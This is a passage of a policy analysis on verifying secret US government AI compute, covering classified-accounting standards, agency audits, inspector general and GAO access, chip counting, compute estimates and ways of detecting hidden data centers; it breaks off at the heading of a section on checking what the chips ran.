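The Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB) writes the accounting rules for federal agencies. According to FASAB's *Classified Activities*, DoD warned the board in August 2016, while preparing for its first full audits, that following some of those rules could expose classified information. The board responded in 2018 with *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 56* (SFFAS 56). The standard covers only unclassified financial reports, and agencies must still follow the ordinary rules in their classified accounts.

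An agency that uses the standard first has to establish that a figure or disclosure is classified, which it can do for a whole program or a single transaction. It can then make three kinds of change:

1. It can move an amount from one line of its public statements to another without explanation, or leave out a disclosure that the rules normally require. This must not change the agency's overall result for the year or its net position, which is what it owns minus what it owes.
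2. It can leave a whole organization out of its accounts and have another agency include it. This can change the totals for both agencies.
3. It can make further changes that the board allows in separate documents called Interpretations. These can also change the totals.

The board issued the first such document, Interpretation 8, in March 2019, but it is itself classified. The board published a chart of the decisions an agency must make, but outsiders still can't tell how far Interpretation 8 lets an agency's totals differ from the true figures.

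Every agency must state in its financial report that accounting standards allow changes to protect classified information, whether or not it has made any. It may not say whether it has made such changes. The financial report for the whole government adds only that changes "may have been made."

Suppose an intelligence agency owns the hypothetical $1 billion data center and has $14 billion in total assets. Its balance sheet could take any of these forms.

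| | Classified accounts | Public accounts, amount moved to another line | Public accounts, data center moved to another agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $6 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Supplies | $3 billion | $4 billion | $3 billion |
| Cash at the Treasury | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Total assets | $14 billion | $14 billion | $13 billion |

In the second column, a quarter of the "supplies" are really a data center. An outsider might notice that supplies had risen by $1 billion since the previous year, but buying more actual supplies could have caused the same increase. The third column shows the case where the data center has its own staff and budget and so counts as an organization. Some other agency's assets would then be $1 billion higher, and nothing in either agency's accounts would connect the two changes.

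A cleared auditor would start from the first column. The agency must tell the auditor whether and how it used the standard, so the auditor can count the accelerators, check their recorded value, and confirm that the public version differs only in ways the standard allows. The altered public version still counts as following generally accepted accounting principles, so the agency could publish a clean opinion on statements that list a data center as supplies.

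To check the public version, the auditor needs a record connecting each altered figure to the true one. FASAB proposed requiring such records but dropped the requirement because it thought accounting standards should not be so specific about documentation. It still expects agencies to keep the records, but DoD may not do so reliably, since it has trouble documenting ordinary changes to its accounts. Congress could require each agency to keep a classified table of every amount moved, where it came from and where it went.

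### Arguments over the standard

FASAB's main argument was that if agencies could not alter individual figures, some might have to classify their entire financial statements. The government might then have to classify much of its combined accounts as well, leaving the public with even less information. The board also considered having agencies disclose when they had used the standard, but concluded that this would itself reveal classified information, since readers could see which agencies had something to hide and in which year they started hiding it.

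Most agencies that commented supported the change. The CIA, commenting as an unnamed "other government agency," wrote that protecting classified information "takes precedence over financial statements," according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Financial Accounts May Be “Modified” to Shield Classified Programs*.

DoD's inspector general objected to the proposal, arguing that it gave financial managers an arbitrary way to report and that including summary amounts in the overall statements would not necessarily expose secrets. The office also asked the board to clarify whether agencies could record false amounts to mislead readers, which it thought no accounting rule should allow. The accounting firm Kearney & Company, which now audits the NRO, wanted secret agencies to follow the normal rules and then either classify their statements or black out the sensitive parts.

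Blacking out a figure lets a public verifier see which figure is missing, but it can also reveal the figure itself. In the example above, anyone who knew the total and the other two lines could subtract to find the hidden $6 billion for equipment. The agency would have to black out a second figure to prevent this, and the public version would soon contain very little.

The board's concern about identifying agencies was therefore reasonable, but it doesn't justify withholding the scale of the changes from the public. The Treasury could publish the total amount that all agencies moved between lines. Readers would then know whether the changes came to $2 billion or $200 billion, without learning which agencies made them.

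For now, a foreign government can't use an agency's public accounts as evidence that the agency has no large AI data center.

### What audits of the intelligence agencies have found

Intelligence agencies must have their accounts audited every year. Under *50 U.S.C. § 3108*, agency heads had to take "all reasonable steps" to get clean opinions by the fiscal 2016 audit. Each agency's chief financial officer sends the audit report to the congressional intelligence committees. Agency inspectors general typically hire an outside accounting firm to conduct the audit.

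The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite images and maps, missed that deadline by years. For fiscal 2025 its outside auditor issued a disclaimer, according to NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The auditor found material weaknesses in property records, purchasing and agency-wide controls. Several of its recommendations would be just as relevant to a new AI data center:

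- NGA should add completeness tests to its yearly inventory.
- It should get detailed cost records from the agency building its new campus in St. Louis, so that it can record the cost of each asset separately.
- It should get evidence of what it received and what it cost before approving payments for goods and services that other agencies provide.
- It should charge costs to the correct one of the two intelligence budgets when a contract uses money from both.

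The largest unclassified parts of DoD have similar problems, so NGA's disclaimer is better evidence of poor records than of a conflict between secrecy and auditing. NGA hoped for a clean opinion for fiscal 2026, but in the spring its inspector general thought it was too early to say whether it would get one.

Less is public about the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Its inspector general also hired an outside firm, which examined the fiscal 2025 statements and the data behind them. The one-paragraph summary in DIA OIG's *Independent Auditor's Report on the Defense Intelligence Agency Financial Statements* (2025) gives the final report's date, November 14, 2025, but not the auditor's opinion. The same audit law covers the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the intelligence committees receive its results too.

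DoD's plan to reduce the number of separate audits does not apply to the intelligence agencies, according to NGA's inspector general. Auditors might therefore examine a secret data center more closely at an intelligence agency than at a larger, more open part of DoD, because a missing $1 billion matters more in a smaller set of accounts.

The public sometimes sees part of a secret agency's audit. In February 2017, after a freedom of information request, the NRO released Kearney & Company's *Independent Auditor's Report* (2017), which covers fiscal 2015. The agency released the three pages containing the auditor's opinion in full, but only parts of the 12-page report on financial controls and the three-page report on compliance with laws and contracts. The report on controls would be more useful for checking AI spending, because it should identify the records that auditors found unreliable.

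Inspectors general can also examine an AI program directly. In February 2026, the inspectors general of DoD and NGA published a joint evaluation of Maven, a program that uses AI to find objects in satellite and aircraft images and video. They found that NGA had made significant progress in adopting Maven but had no formal process for deciding which AI capabilities to develop next. Evaluators with that much access could also be asked to count the computers behind Maven, which this evaluation did not do.

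### The NRO's unspent billions

The NRO's finances were not always so orderly. The government did not admit that the agency existed until 1992. Two years later, the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that the NRO had not properly disclosed the cost of its new headquarters in Virginia, more than $300 million. Congressional overseers began to examine the agency's accounts more closely, and in 1995 they found that it had built up a reserve of unspent money. Early public estimates put the reserve at more than $1 billion, and by mid-1996 the figure had risen to about $4 billion.

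The money had accumulated gradually. Congress often funded satellites well before the NRO needed to pay contractors. When satellites lasted longer than expected or work fell behind schedule, the NRO kept the money instead of asking for less the next year. Its program offices kept separate accounts, partly for secrecy, and its leaders had no reliable figure for the total.

In February 1996 CIA director John Deutch and Defense Secretary William Perry removed the NRO's director, Jeffrey Harris, and his deputy, Jimmie Hill. The NRO brought in new financial managers, and the government redirected some of the money to other uses. The NRO's current run of clean audit opinions did not start until fiscal 2009, more than a decade later.

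The case is useful because Congress had approved the money. Cleared committee staff could see each year's request, and each request could look reasonable by itself. They lacked a dependable total for what remained from earlier years. If an agency received $1 billion a year for a program and spent only $800 million, after five years it would have

5 × ($1 billion − $0.8 billion) = $1 billion,

which is enough to buy the hypothetical data center without a new request. Limits on how long agencies can use their money, and on what they can use it for, would restrict such a purchase, but some accounts have looser limits than others.

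A verifier should ask for unspent balances as well as new funding. The statement of budgetary resources, one of the four standard financial statements, reports unspent balances. If auditors had tested a complete version of that statement in the early 1990s, they would probably have found the National Reconnaissance Office's reserve of unspent funds sooner.

### The inspector general and the Secretary of Defense

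The head of a federal department normally can't stop its inspector general from carrying out an audit. DoD is an exception under 5 U.S.C. 408, the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* section. The Secretary of Defense may take control of an audit, or prohibit it, if it requires access to information about:

- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence or counterintelligence
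- other DoD units' current criminal investigations related to national security
- any other matter whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security.

An audit of a secret AI data center would probably fall into at least one of these categories. The Secretary can stop the audit before it starts or when it is nearly complete, and can also block a subpoena or access to particular information. The Secretary must first determine that the prohibition is necessary to protect national security interests, but does not need the agreement of a court or committee.

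But the Secretary can't use this power without Congress finding out. The inspector general must notify the armed services committees and other appropriate committees within 30 days, and the Secretary then has another 30 days to give reasons. If the Secretary stopped an audit of the data center on March 1, the committees would know by March 31 and have an explanation by April 30. They could then hold hearings or withhold money from the program, but they could not restart the audit.

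A program could also obstruct an audit without any order from the Secretary. Under the 2024 Department of Defense instruction on SAPs, a person who already has access to a program must nominate each new person who needs it, and another official must approve the request. These rules apply to the inspector general's office too. If a program manager took eight months to process an auditor's nomination, the delay would not clearly count as a prohibition under the law, so Congress might never be notified.

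Congress could fix this by requiring the inspector general to report a request for access as refused if DoD has not granted it within, say, 30 days. DoD could also add several auditor positions in the inspector general's office to the list of positions with access to all its SAPs. Those auditors would not need a new nomination for each program, and they could look for programs that nobody had mentioned to them.

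Inspectors general can also disclose obstruction in the reports they send to Congress every six months. NGA did not try to interfere with its inspector general's independence between April and September 2025, according to an earlier edition of NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). This is reassuring, but it covers only one office over six months.

An inspector general's independence also depends on job security. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed DoD's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge ruled that September that Trump had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, but did not reinstate them. An inspector general who can be fired without warning has more reason to avoid a confrontation over a secret program, and finding a replacement may take months. The dismissals don't show,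 however, that later audits were biased.

The NSA inspector general's office also appears to have lacked a permanent head. An acting inspector general introduced NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for the six months to March 2025. A year later, a deputy inspector general, Kevin Gerrity, introduced NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress 1 October 2025 to 31 March 2026* (2026). The office kept working and publishing reports despite the vacancy.

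From fiscal 2027, the outside accounting firm that audits the whole department will also need access to secret programs. Contractors can see SAP information only if their contract covers it, so the wording of the firm's contract will help determine which programs it can examine. Kearney's work at the NRO shows that a private firm can audit a very secret organization, but DoD's firm will have a harder job because it will need access to programs across many organizations.

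### Contract auditors

The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) checks the prices and costs that contractors charge DoD. It is well placed to find accelerators that don't appear in the government's property records, because its auditors can examine the contractor's invoices and accounts. According to DCAA's *Management Discussion and Analysis*, the agency works under DoD's comptroller, who also leads the department's effort to pass its financial audit. DCAA is therefore independent of the program office that signed the contract, but not of DoD.

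The SAP central office runs a special process for contract audits of secret programs. The 2024 Department of Defense directive says this process should give auditors the information they need while limiting the need for detailed briefings. Suppose a contractor bills DoD for 1,000 accelerators at $35,000 each. An auditor could compare the $35 million bill with the supplier's invoice and the delivery record without learning what the accelerators were for.

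Giving auditors narrow briefings is a sensible compromise for checking costs, because it protects the program's purpose and still lets an auditor catch a false bill. Such audits could provide good evidence of how many chips DoD bought, but they are less useful for determining what the chips did. Narrow briefings could also stop auditors from connecting related contracts. If one company supplied the accelerators, another the building and a third the electricity, three auditors might each approve a correct bill without realizing that the bills were for the same data center.

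A verifier could address this by assigning all of a site's contracts to one cleared auditor. That auditor would know more about the secret program than the other auditors, but the program would not have to brief every auditor in detail. Staffing could be a harder problem, because the contract auditors now checking warehouses for DoD's financial audit have less time to examine contractors' bills.

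### GAO at the Pentagon

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so the Secretary of Defense can't direct its audits or dismiss its staff. But GAO needs the Defense Department's permission to see a special access program (SAP), and it needs separate permission for each project. The director of the SAP central office must first consult both parties' leaders on the defense committees, unless a law already requires GAO to do the work.

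GAO had reviewed SAPs since the 1980s, but DoD's main directive on them did not mention GAO until 2010. The 2010 version said that GAO staff "shall be granted SAP access" if they had the right clearance and the director agreed after consulting committee leaders, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Directive Allows for GAO Access to Intel Programs*. The 2024 instruction says only that DoD "may" grant access, though the director could refuse under the 2010 version too.

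Project-by-project access suits an audit with a clear subject. If Congress told GAO to audit the hypothetical data center, GAO could name the program, the staff who needed access and the records they wanted. This kind of access works less well for checking whether DoD has unreported data centers, because GAO would have to request access to programs it could not name. Congress could help by defining a project broadly, for example as "all DoD sites with more than 1,000 accelerators."

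### GAO and the intelligence agencies

GAO has had much more trouble auditing the CIA. It stopped actively auditing the agency in the early 1960s because the CIA would not give it enough information, according to GAO's *Central Intelligence Agency* (2001). The law also barred GAO from some CIA accounts that do not require ordinary receipts, and GAO could not compel the CIA to provide foreign intelligence information. Congress rarely asked GAO to examine the CIA, so GAO decided not to pursue the matter.

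By 2001, GAO asked the CIA for information mostly for studies of threats to the country or for government-wide reviews. GAO was most successful when the CIA did not think GAO was overseeing it.

DoD's intelligence agencies cooperated with GAO more than the CIA did. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a 1994 memo in which the CIA's Stanley Moskowitz wrote that the DoD agencies generally did not follow the CIA's "hard line" and sought to work with GAO. GAO might therefore find it easier to examine an AI data center at NGA than one at the CIA, even if both were equally secret.

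The CIA's position had legal support inside the executive branch. In 1988 the Justice Department concluded that Congress had made its intelligence committees its only means of obtaining confidential intelligence information. When Congress considered a bill in 2010 to confirm GAO's authority, the White House threatened a veto. Gene Dodaro, then GAO's acting head, replied that neither the wording of the law nor its history supported the Justice Department's reading. Kel McClanahan, who runs the legal advocacy group National Security Counselors, recounts the dispute in *Testimony Before the U.S. Senate Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee* (McClanahan, 2023).

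Congress settled on a compromise that left the details to the Director of National Intelligence, whose office issued *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (ICD 114) in 2011. (The Comptroller General heads GAO.) ICD 114 directs intelligence agencies to cooperate with GAO "to the fullest extent possible" and not to refuse requests categorically. An agency that denies a request must explain why in writing and should look for another way to help.

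But ICD 114 also says that agencies generally should not give GAO information within the congressional intelligence committees' jurisdiction for an audit of core intelligence work. It defines that work to include collecting and analyzing intelligence, and "intelligence funding," so the exclusion would cover a GAO audit of how much an intelligence agency spent on AI.

ICD 114 could also affect a DoD data center. DoD's own rules usually take priority for its intelligence agencies, but not when GAO asks for national intelligence information about an activity that the National Intelligence Program funds even in part. Suppose that program paid $50 million toward the hypothetical data center and DoD paid the other $950 million. If GAO asked about the intelligence work done there, the directive would still apply.

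McClanahan overstates the case in arguing that ICD 114 leaves GAO with "basically nothing" to investigate. Dodaro testified in 2018 that GAO had been able to examine intelligence agencies' facilities and contract management, both useful subjects for anyone looking for a data center. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016) also describes a revival of GAO's work on intelligence contractors after the directive. But Dodaro also told Congress that GAO still needed help to get agencies to cooperate, and he repeated the point in later years.

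McClanahan's strongest evidence is the CIA's own regulation for carrying out the directive, ICD 114. If an intelligence committee asks GAO to collect information that the directive lets the CIA withhold, the CIA sends the information to the committee instead, so GAO can't check it against other records. For an audit of AI spending, committee staff would have to do the detailed work themselves. McClanahan notes that GAO has more employees with Top Secret intelligence clearances than the two intelligence committees have staff, so the rule excludes many of the people best able to help.

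The CIA can reasonably argue that every additional reader increases the risk of a leak, and that the intelligence committees exist to oversee the agency. These are good reasons to keep informants' names from GAO, but weaker reasons to withhold computer invoices, particularly from auditors the government already trusts with DoD's most secret programs.

GAO's access to intelligence agencies' information could change without a vote in Congress. The U.S. Code's *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States* (2021), which required ICD 114, lets the Director of National Intelligence amend the directive after consulting the Comptroller General. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists ICD 114 but says that intelligence policies are under review to ensure they comply with executive direction. Dodaro's 15-year term as Comptroller General ended in December 2025,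 and an acting head took over. A temporary leader may be less willing to argue with the agencies for years over access.

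## Counting chips and estimating compute

A cleared auditor inside the hypothetical data center could count its accelerators even if DoD's accounts were useless. The auditor could then estimate the site's computing capacity from the number of chips and their speed. People without access must estimate it from roofs, power lines and sales records, which works much better for a commercial AI campus than for a 30-megawatt building on a military base.

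### The physical count

The verifier would start with contracts, invoices and delivery notes, which should show how many accelerators DoD bought for the site, ideally with serial numbers. The verifier would then subtract the chips that failed, went back to the supplier or moved elsewhere to get the number that should be in the hall.

Even the unit of counting can cause errors. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, and one common rack holds 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. According to *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to how it estimates data center capacity, people in the industry often say GB200 when they are counting B200s. An order for "10,000 GB200s" could therefore mean 10,000 GPUs or 20,000.

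Within minutes, management software can list the serial numbers of all the chips it can reach in the data hall. But the operator runs that software, and it misses machines that are switched off or on another network, so inspectors would also need to open servers and read the labels. They should also check the building for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared clusters, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests. An inspector could compare the floor plan with outside measurements and follow each large power cable to its end.

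If a contractor owns the chips, the verifier has to get the starting list from the contractor and needs a contract that grants access to the site. The contractor may also serve several customers from the same racks, so the verifier would have to find out which machines DoD used and when.

Rented cloud capacity never becomes government property, and counting chips on one day is a poor way to measure how much of it DoD used. If DoD paid a cloud company $20 million for October, at an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, it would get about 6.7 million accelerator-hours. It could use them by running about 9,000 accelerators all month or 90,000 for three days, and an inspector who arrived on October 20 might find none in use. The verifier would need the company's usage logs as well as its bills.

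### A full count or a sample

Inspectors could feasibly count all 20,000 accelerators. At 20 seconds each, the count would take 111 hours of work, so ten inspectors could finish in about a day and a half. The program would probably object because opening a server usually means shutting it down. As a compromise, inspectors could count all the racks (about 278 if each held 72 chips) and open only a sample of the servers.

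Checking 300 of the 20,000 serial numbers at random would probably reveal the loss of 1% of the chips. If only 10 chips were stolen, the check would have just a 14% chance of including any of them.

Ten chips make no difference to an estimate of the site's compute, but they could matter under a strict agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and ways to verify them. One proposal would start monitoring at 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers also use as a unit of compute. A verifier enforcing that rule could not ignore a gap of 0.1%, or 20 chips.

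It would make sense for inspectors to count every chip once and then rely on samples, provided that something stops chips from leaving between visits. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose security cameras for this and think such inspections could begin immediately, without new technology. If DoD had several sites, inspectors should count the chips at all of them on the same day or seal each site as they finish. Otherwise, servers could be trucked from one site to another and counted twice.

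### From chips to operations

Once the verifier has a count, the formula is

operations = chips × peak rate × share used × time.

At the hypothetical data center's rate of 8 × 10^18 useful operations per second, 10^26 takes about 145 days.

The same method gives a rough limit for the AI Arsenal. If DoD received all $29.5 billion and paid $50,000 per installed chip, it could buy at most

$29.5 billion ÷ $50,000 = 590,000 accelerators.

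Together they would perform 2.36 × 10^20 useful operations per second and reach 10^26 in about five days. The time changes in proportion to each assumption, so errors in the assumptions multiply.

| Assumption | Time to 10^26, hypothetical site | Time to 10^26, whole request |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 145 days | 4.9 days |
| Chips twice as fast | 72 days | 2.5 days |
| 20% of peak speed instead of 40% | 289 days | 9.8 days |
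| $100,000 per installed chip | 289 days | 9.8 days |
| $100,000 per chip and 20% of peak speed | 579 days | 19.6 days |

Hardened buildings that meet the security rules for intelligence work could well push the cost above $50,000 per chip. DoD also plans to spread the chips across several sites, and a training run that used all the chips would lose time sending data between sites, though that may not last. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that training across many sites will soon be almost as efficient as training in one place, so that their proposals still work if it is.

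The government would have other secret clusters besides the AI Arsenal. In May 2026, OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* summarized reports of a secret $9 billion package for AI chips and infrastructure at agencies such as the NSA and CIA. If accelerators cost $50,000 each, $9 billion would pay for 180,000 of them, which could perform 10^26 operations in 16 days. The Next Web reports that the government relies on Anthropic's models because it has too few chips to run other companies' models. This is some evidence that the government does not already have a large hidden stock of chips in use.

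### Checking the assumptions against current chips

A chip's peak rate depends on how precisely it stores numbers. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use, and about half as many with 16-bit numbers. The assumed rate of 10^15 is close to the 16-bit rate. Nvidia's data sheets usually list double the rate at each precision, because the listed figures include a shortcut called sparsity that most work can't use. A verifier who copied the wrong figure from a data sheet could overstate a site's compute fourfold.

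The price of $50,000 per chip is also plausible for an H100. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler's order of servers containing 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip, excluding the cost of a building. Smugglers presumably charge more than legal sellers, though.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one legal site, a Google data center, cost $9 billion and has the computing power of 199,000 H100s, or about $45,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have cost $15 billion and have the computing power of 904,000 H100s, or less than $17,000 each. Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every site, so these figures aren't Google's actual prices.

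At the Omaha site's current cost, $29.5 billion would buy the equivalent of about 650,000 H100s. They would perform 10^26 operations in a little over two days, using 8-bit numbers and running at 40% of peak speed. At the cost projected for 2028, the same money would buy 1.8 million H100-equivalents, which would perform as many operations in about 20 hours. Five days is therefore a cautious estimate, unless security makes DoD's buildings much more expensive than commercial ones.

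### Comparing money, electricity and chips

Spending, electricity use and chip counts each give a separate estimate of a site's size. Epoch AI typically puts the cost of an AI data center at $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. At that rate a 30-megawatt site should cost $900 million, close to the hypothetical site's $1 billion.

Electricity use matches the number of chips less closely. An H100 server draws about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment and then, in most cases, 20% to 40% for cooling and power losses. By that method, 20,000 H100s would need 36 to 41 megawatts. A verifier who found 20,000 H100s at a site that drew only 30 megawatts should ask whether all of them were running, though the gap could also be an error in the estimate. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth only 80% of the time.

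Larger mismatches would tell the verifier where to look next.

| Chips paid for | Chips in the hall | Chips the electricity could run | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | High prices, chips in storage, or a second site |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | A hidden room, a contractor's own chips, or wasteful cooling |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | Idle chips, or a generator that bypasses the meter |
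| 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | Chips bought by another program or owned by a contractor |

Falsifying all three figures consistently is hard because the accountants, the electricity supplier and the people in the hall keep separate records. But even if the figures agree perfectly, they cover only the site the verifier visited. A second data center with its own budget and power supply would not change any of them.

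### What satellites, permits and power lines show

Outsiders usually find AI data centers through public reports. Epoch AI starts with news stories, company announcements, social media and earlier databases, then confirms each site with satellite images. Its analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse.

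Analysts can also estimate a building's power use from its cooling equipment. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans at 5.5 meters across, and calculated that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. This almost exactly matched the capacity in a permit. But when they mistook a different kind of cooler for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

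Satellite images are good for checking an owner's claims. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how a company in the United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it had finished a data center's steel structures, but images from that month showed incomplete foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs revealed 35 gas turbines at the AI company xAI's Colossus site, although the permits on offer were for only 15. In both cases, observers already knew where to look. FAS thinks ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, and that smaller ones may not have recognizable features.

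Permits are often more informative than images. Data centers normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications can include blueprints and the generators' capacity. A data center on a military base would leave fewer records. Federal sites generally need air permits too, but the president can exempt them, and local governments usually don't issue building permits for federal land.

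Electricity records could reveal a data center because its demand is high and barely changes between day and night. But cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and some factories have similar patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a federal count of 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States. An investigator would also need the utility's cooperation, and a site with its own power plant might not appear in the utility's records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a later edition of Scher and Thiergart's paper, notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. The hypothetical data center would need only a fraction of that.

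Heat is harder to hide, because nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves as heat. For this reason, Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, according to FAS. But a warm building could also be a factory or a laundry. Baker and colleagues also doubt that satellites and inspections would easily find a data center hidden underwater or otherwise well concealed.

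### What sales and customs records show

Chips can also be traced before they are installed. Very few companies make advanced accelerators, so their sales records cover almost the whole supply. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group, and the remaining 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips in all may be impossible to trace, which would be enough for 50 sites like the hypothetical one.

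Knowing who owns the chips may not help to find a military cluster. If a cloud company runs a building for DoD, sales records would correctly list the cloud company as the owner. Epoch AI often can't tell who rents even the large commercial sites it has studied closely.

Trade records are useful for chips that cross borders. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China. Chips for an American base might also be imported, but the customs record might list only a server manufacturer or distributor, and the final delivery to the base would not cross a border.

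Estimates of chip smuggling show how much these records miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence that smugglers had sent the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, its median estimate was higher, at 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, could not establish how many chips Chinese companies had legally bought through foreign subsidiaries. If the US government can't count the chips that reach a rival despite its export controls, a foreign government is unlikely to work out DoD's holdings from sales data alone.

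### The chance of finding a hidden site

Published estimates mostly concern how large a data center must be before outsiders can find it. Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers in satellite images identified every test site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They attribute the difference to cooling equipment. Data centers above about 10 megawatts tend to have large cooling towers, which are rare on other buildings of that size. At one megawatt, data centers use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and hotels, and at a tenth of a megawatt, the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container.

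The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study by Clymer and applies only when nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that an owner who tried to hide a site might be able to conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The hypothetical data center is at the bottom of that range, with 10,000 to 20,000 H100-equivalents, depending on whether its peak rate is for 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

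Recognizing known data centers is also easier than searching a country for unknown ones. Suppose detection software wrongly flags one in every thousand ordinary buildings. Scanning a million buildings would produce 1,000 false alarms, and someone would have to investigate each one to find a single secret site.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked how much compute China could hide under an agreement with the United States. Its method combined searches for large data centers with chipmakers' customer records. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which outlines the reasoning, puts the share of existing chips located this way at 98.5%. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without leaving unambiguous evidence if it started a year before the deal. The group says its members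 had different intuitions about this and remain uncertain.

Even 0.1% of 20.2 million chips is about 20,000, the number in the hypothetical data center. A search could therefore be very successful by this standard and still miss the site.

### Why a base is a good hiding place

A 30-megawatt data center in an open field should be visible, since it is three times the size at which Clymer's program worked reliably. It is harder to identify on a military base. Many bases already have large buildings, substations, generators and guarded fences, so one more of each attracts little attention. The utility may see only the base's total electricity demand, and construction workers may have security clearances that forbid them to discuss the job.

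A gigawatt campus would draw 33 times as much power. It would probably need new transmission lines and a very large building site, which neighbors and reporters would notice. The largest sites dominate public databases because they are easier to notice. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, and it warns that many sites below 100 megawatts may be missing.

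DoD could also divide the hypothetical data center among 30 bases. Each site would have about 670 accelerators and draw one megawatt, well below the level at which satellite detection works. The portable computing containers that DoD already plans to buy could be even harder to spot. These small clusters would be less convenient for one large training run but well suited to running a finished model.

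Using several methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. If satellite images had a 50% chance of revealing a site, power records 30% and sales records 40%, and these chances were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 79%.

On a base, the same security office might disguise the roof, restrict the power records and route the purchase through a contractor. The true chance could then be much lower than 79%. A foreign intelligence service might do better than these public methods suggest, because it also has spies, intercepted messages and better satellites. But publishing that evidence would reveal how the service got it.

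### Checking a chip's location

Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for buildings, partly because so few factories make the chips. The chips for the AI Arsenal would be good candidates for tracking, since DoD has not bought them yet and a verifier could follow them from the factory.

Servers could also verify roughly where a chip is. In the design that Scher and Thiergart describe, the chip holds a secret digital key. Servers in known places send it a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the servers measure the delay. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometers away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. But someone who extracted the key could use it to answer from another place.

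The imprecision could appeal to DoD, because a verifier might confirm that a chip was in the eastern United States without learning which base it was on. The larger difficulty is that classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so their chips couldn't respond to an outside server. DoD would have to build a secure connection for these checks or let cleared inspectors do them on site.

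US policy on location checks has concentrated on exports. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export. Congress was still weighing stricter export controls in early December 2026, and none of the state or federal AI reporting laws in force requires location checks on chips inside the country. The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* cites a Reuters report that American officials used a simpler method abroad, hiding trackers in some shipments of AI servers, which the government has not officially confirmed.

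If Congress extended location checks to domestic chips, a regulator could compare the responses with manufacturers' lists of every chip they had made. If a secret data center held 20,000 chips, the regulator would see 20,000 chips that never responded. DoD would probably demand an exemption, and the regulator then couldn't tell exempt chips from stolen or smuggled ones unless DoD gave the exempt chips' serial numbers to a cleared office that could subtract them from the total.

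## Checking what the chips ran without exposing secrets

An office could know the serial number and location of every DoD accelerator without knowing what each one was running. Suppose the operators of the hypothetical data center report that it spent the year running a purchased model for logistics staff. An inspector could read their logs or ask for a demonstration, but the operators control that evidence. Researchers have designed ways to test such a report without relying on the operators, and some of these don't require seeing the work itself. They have tested some of the parts, but nobody has built a complete system.

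### Declared and undeclared work

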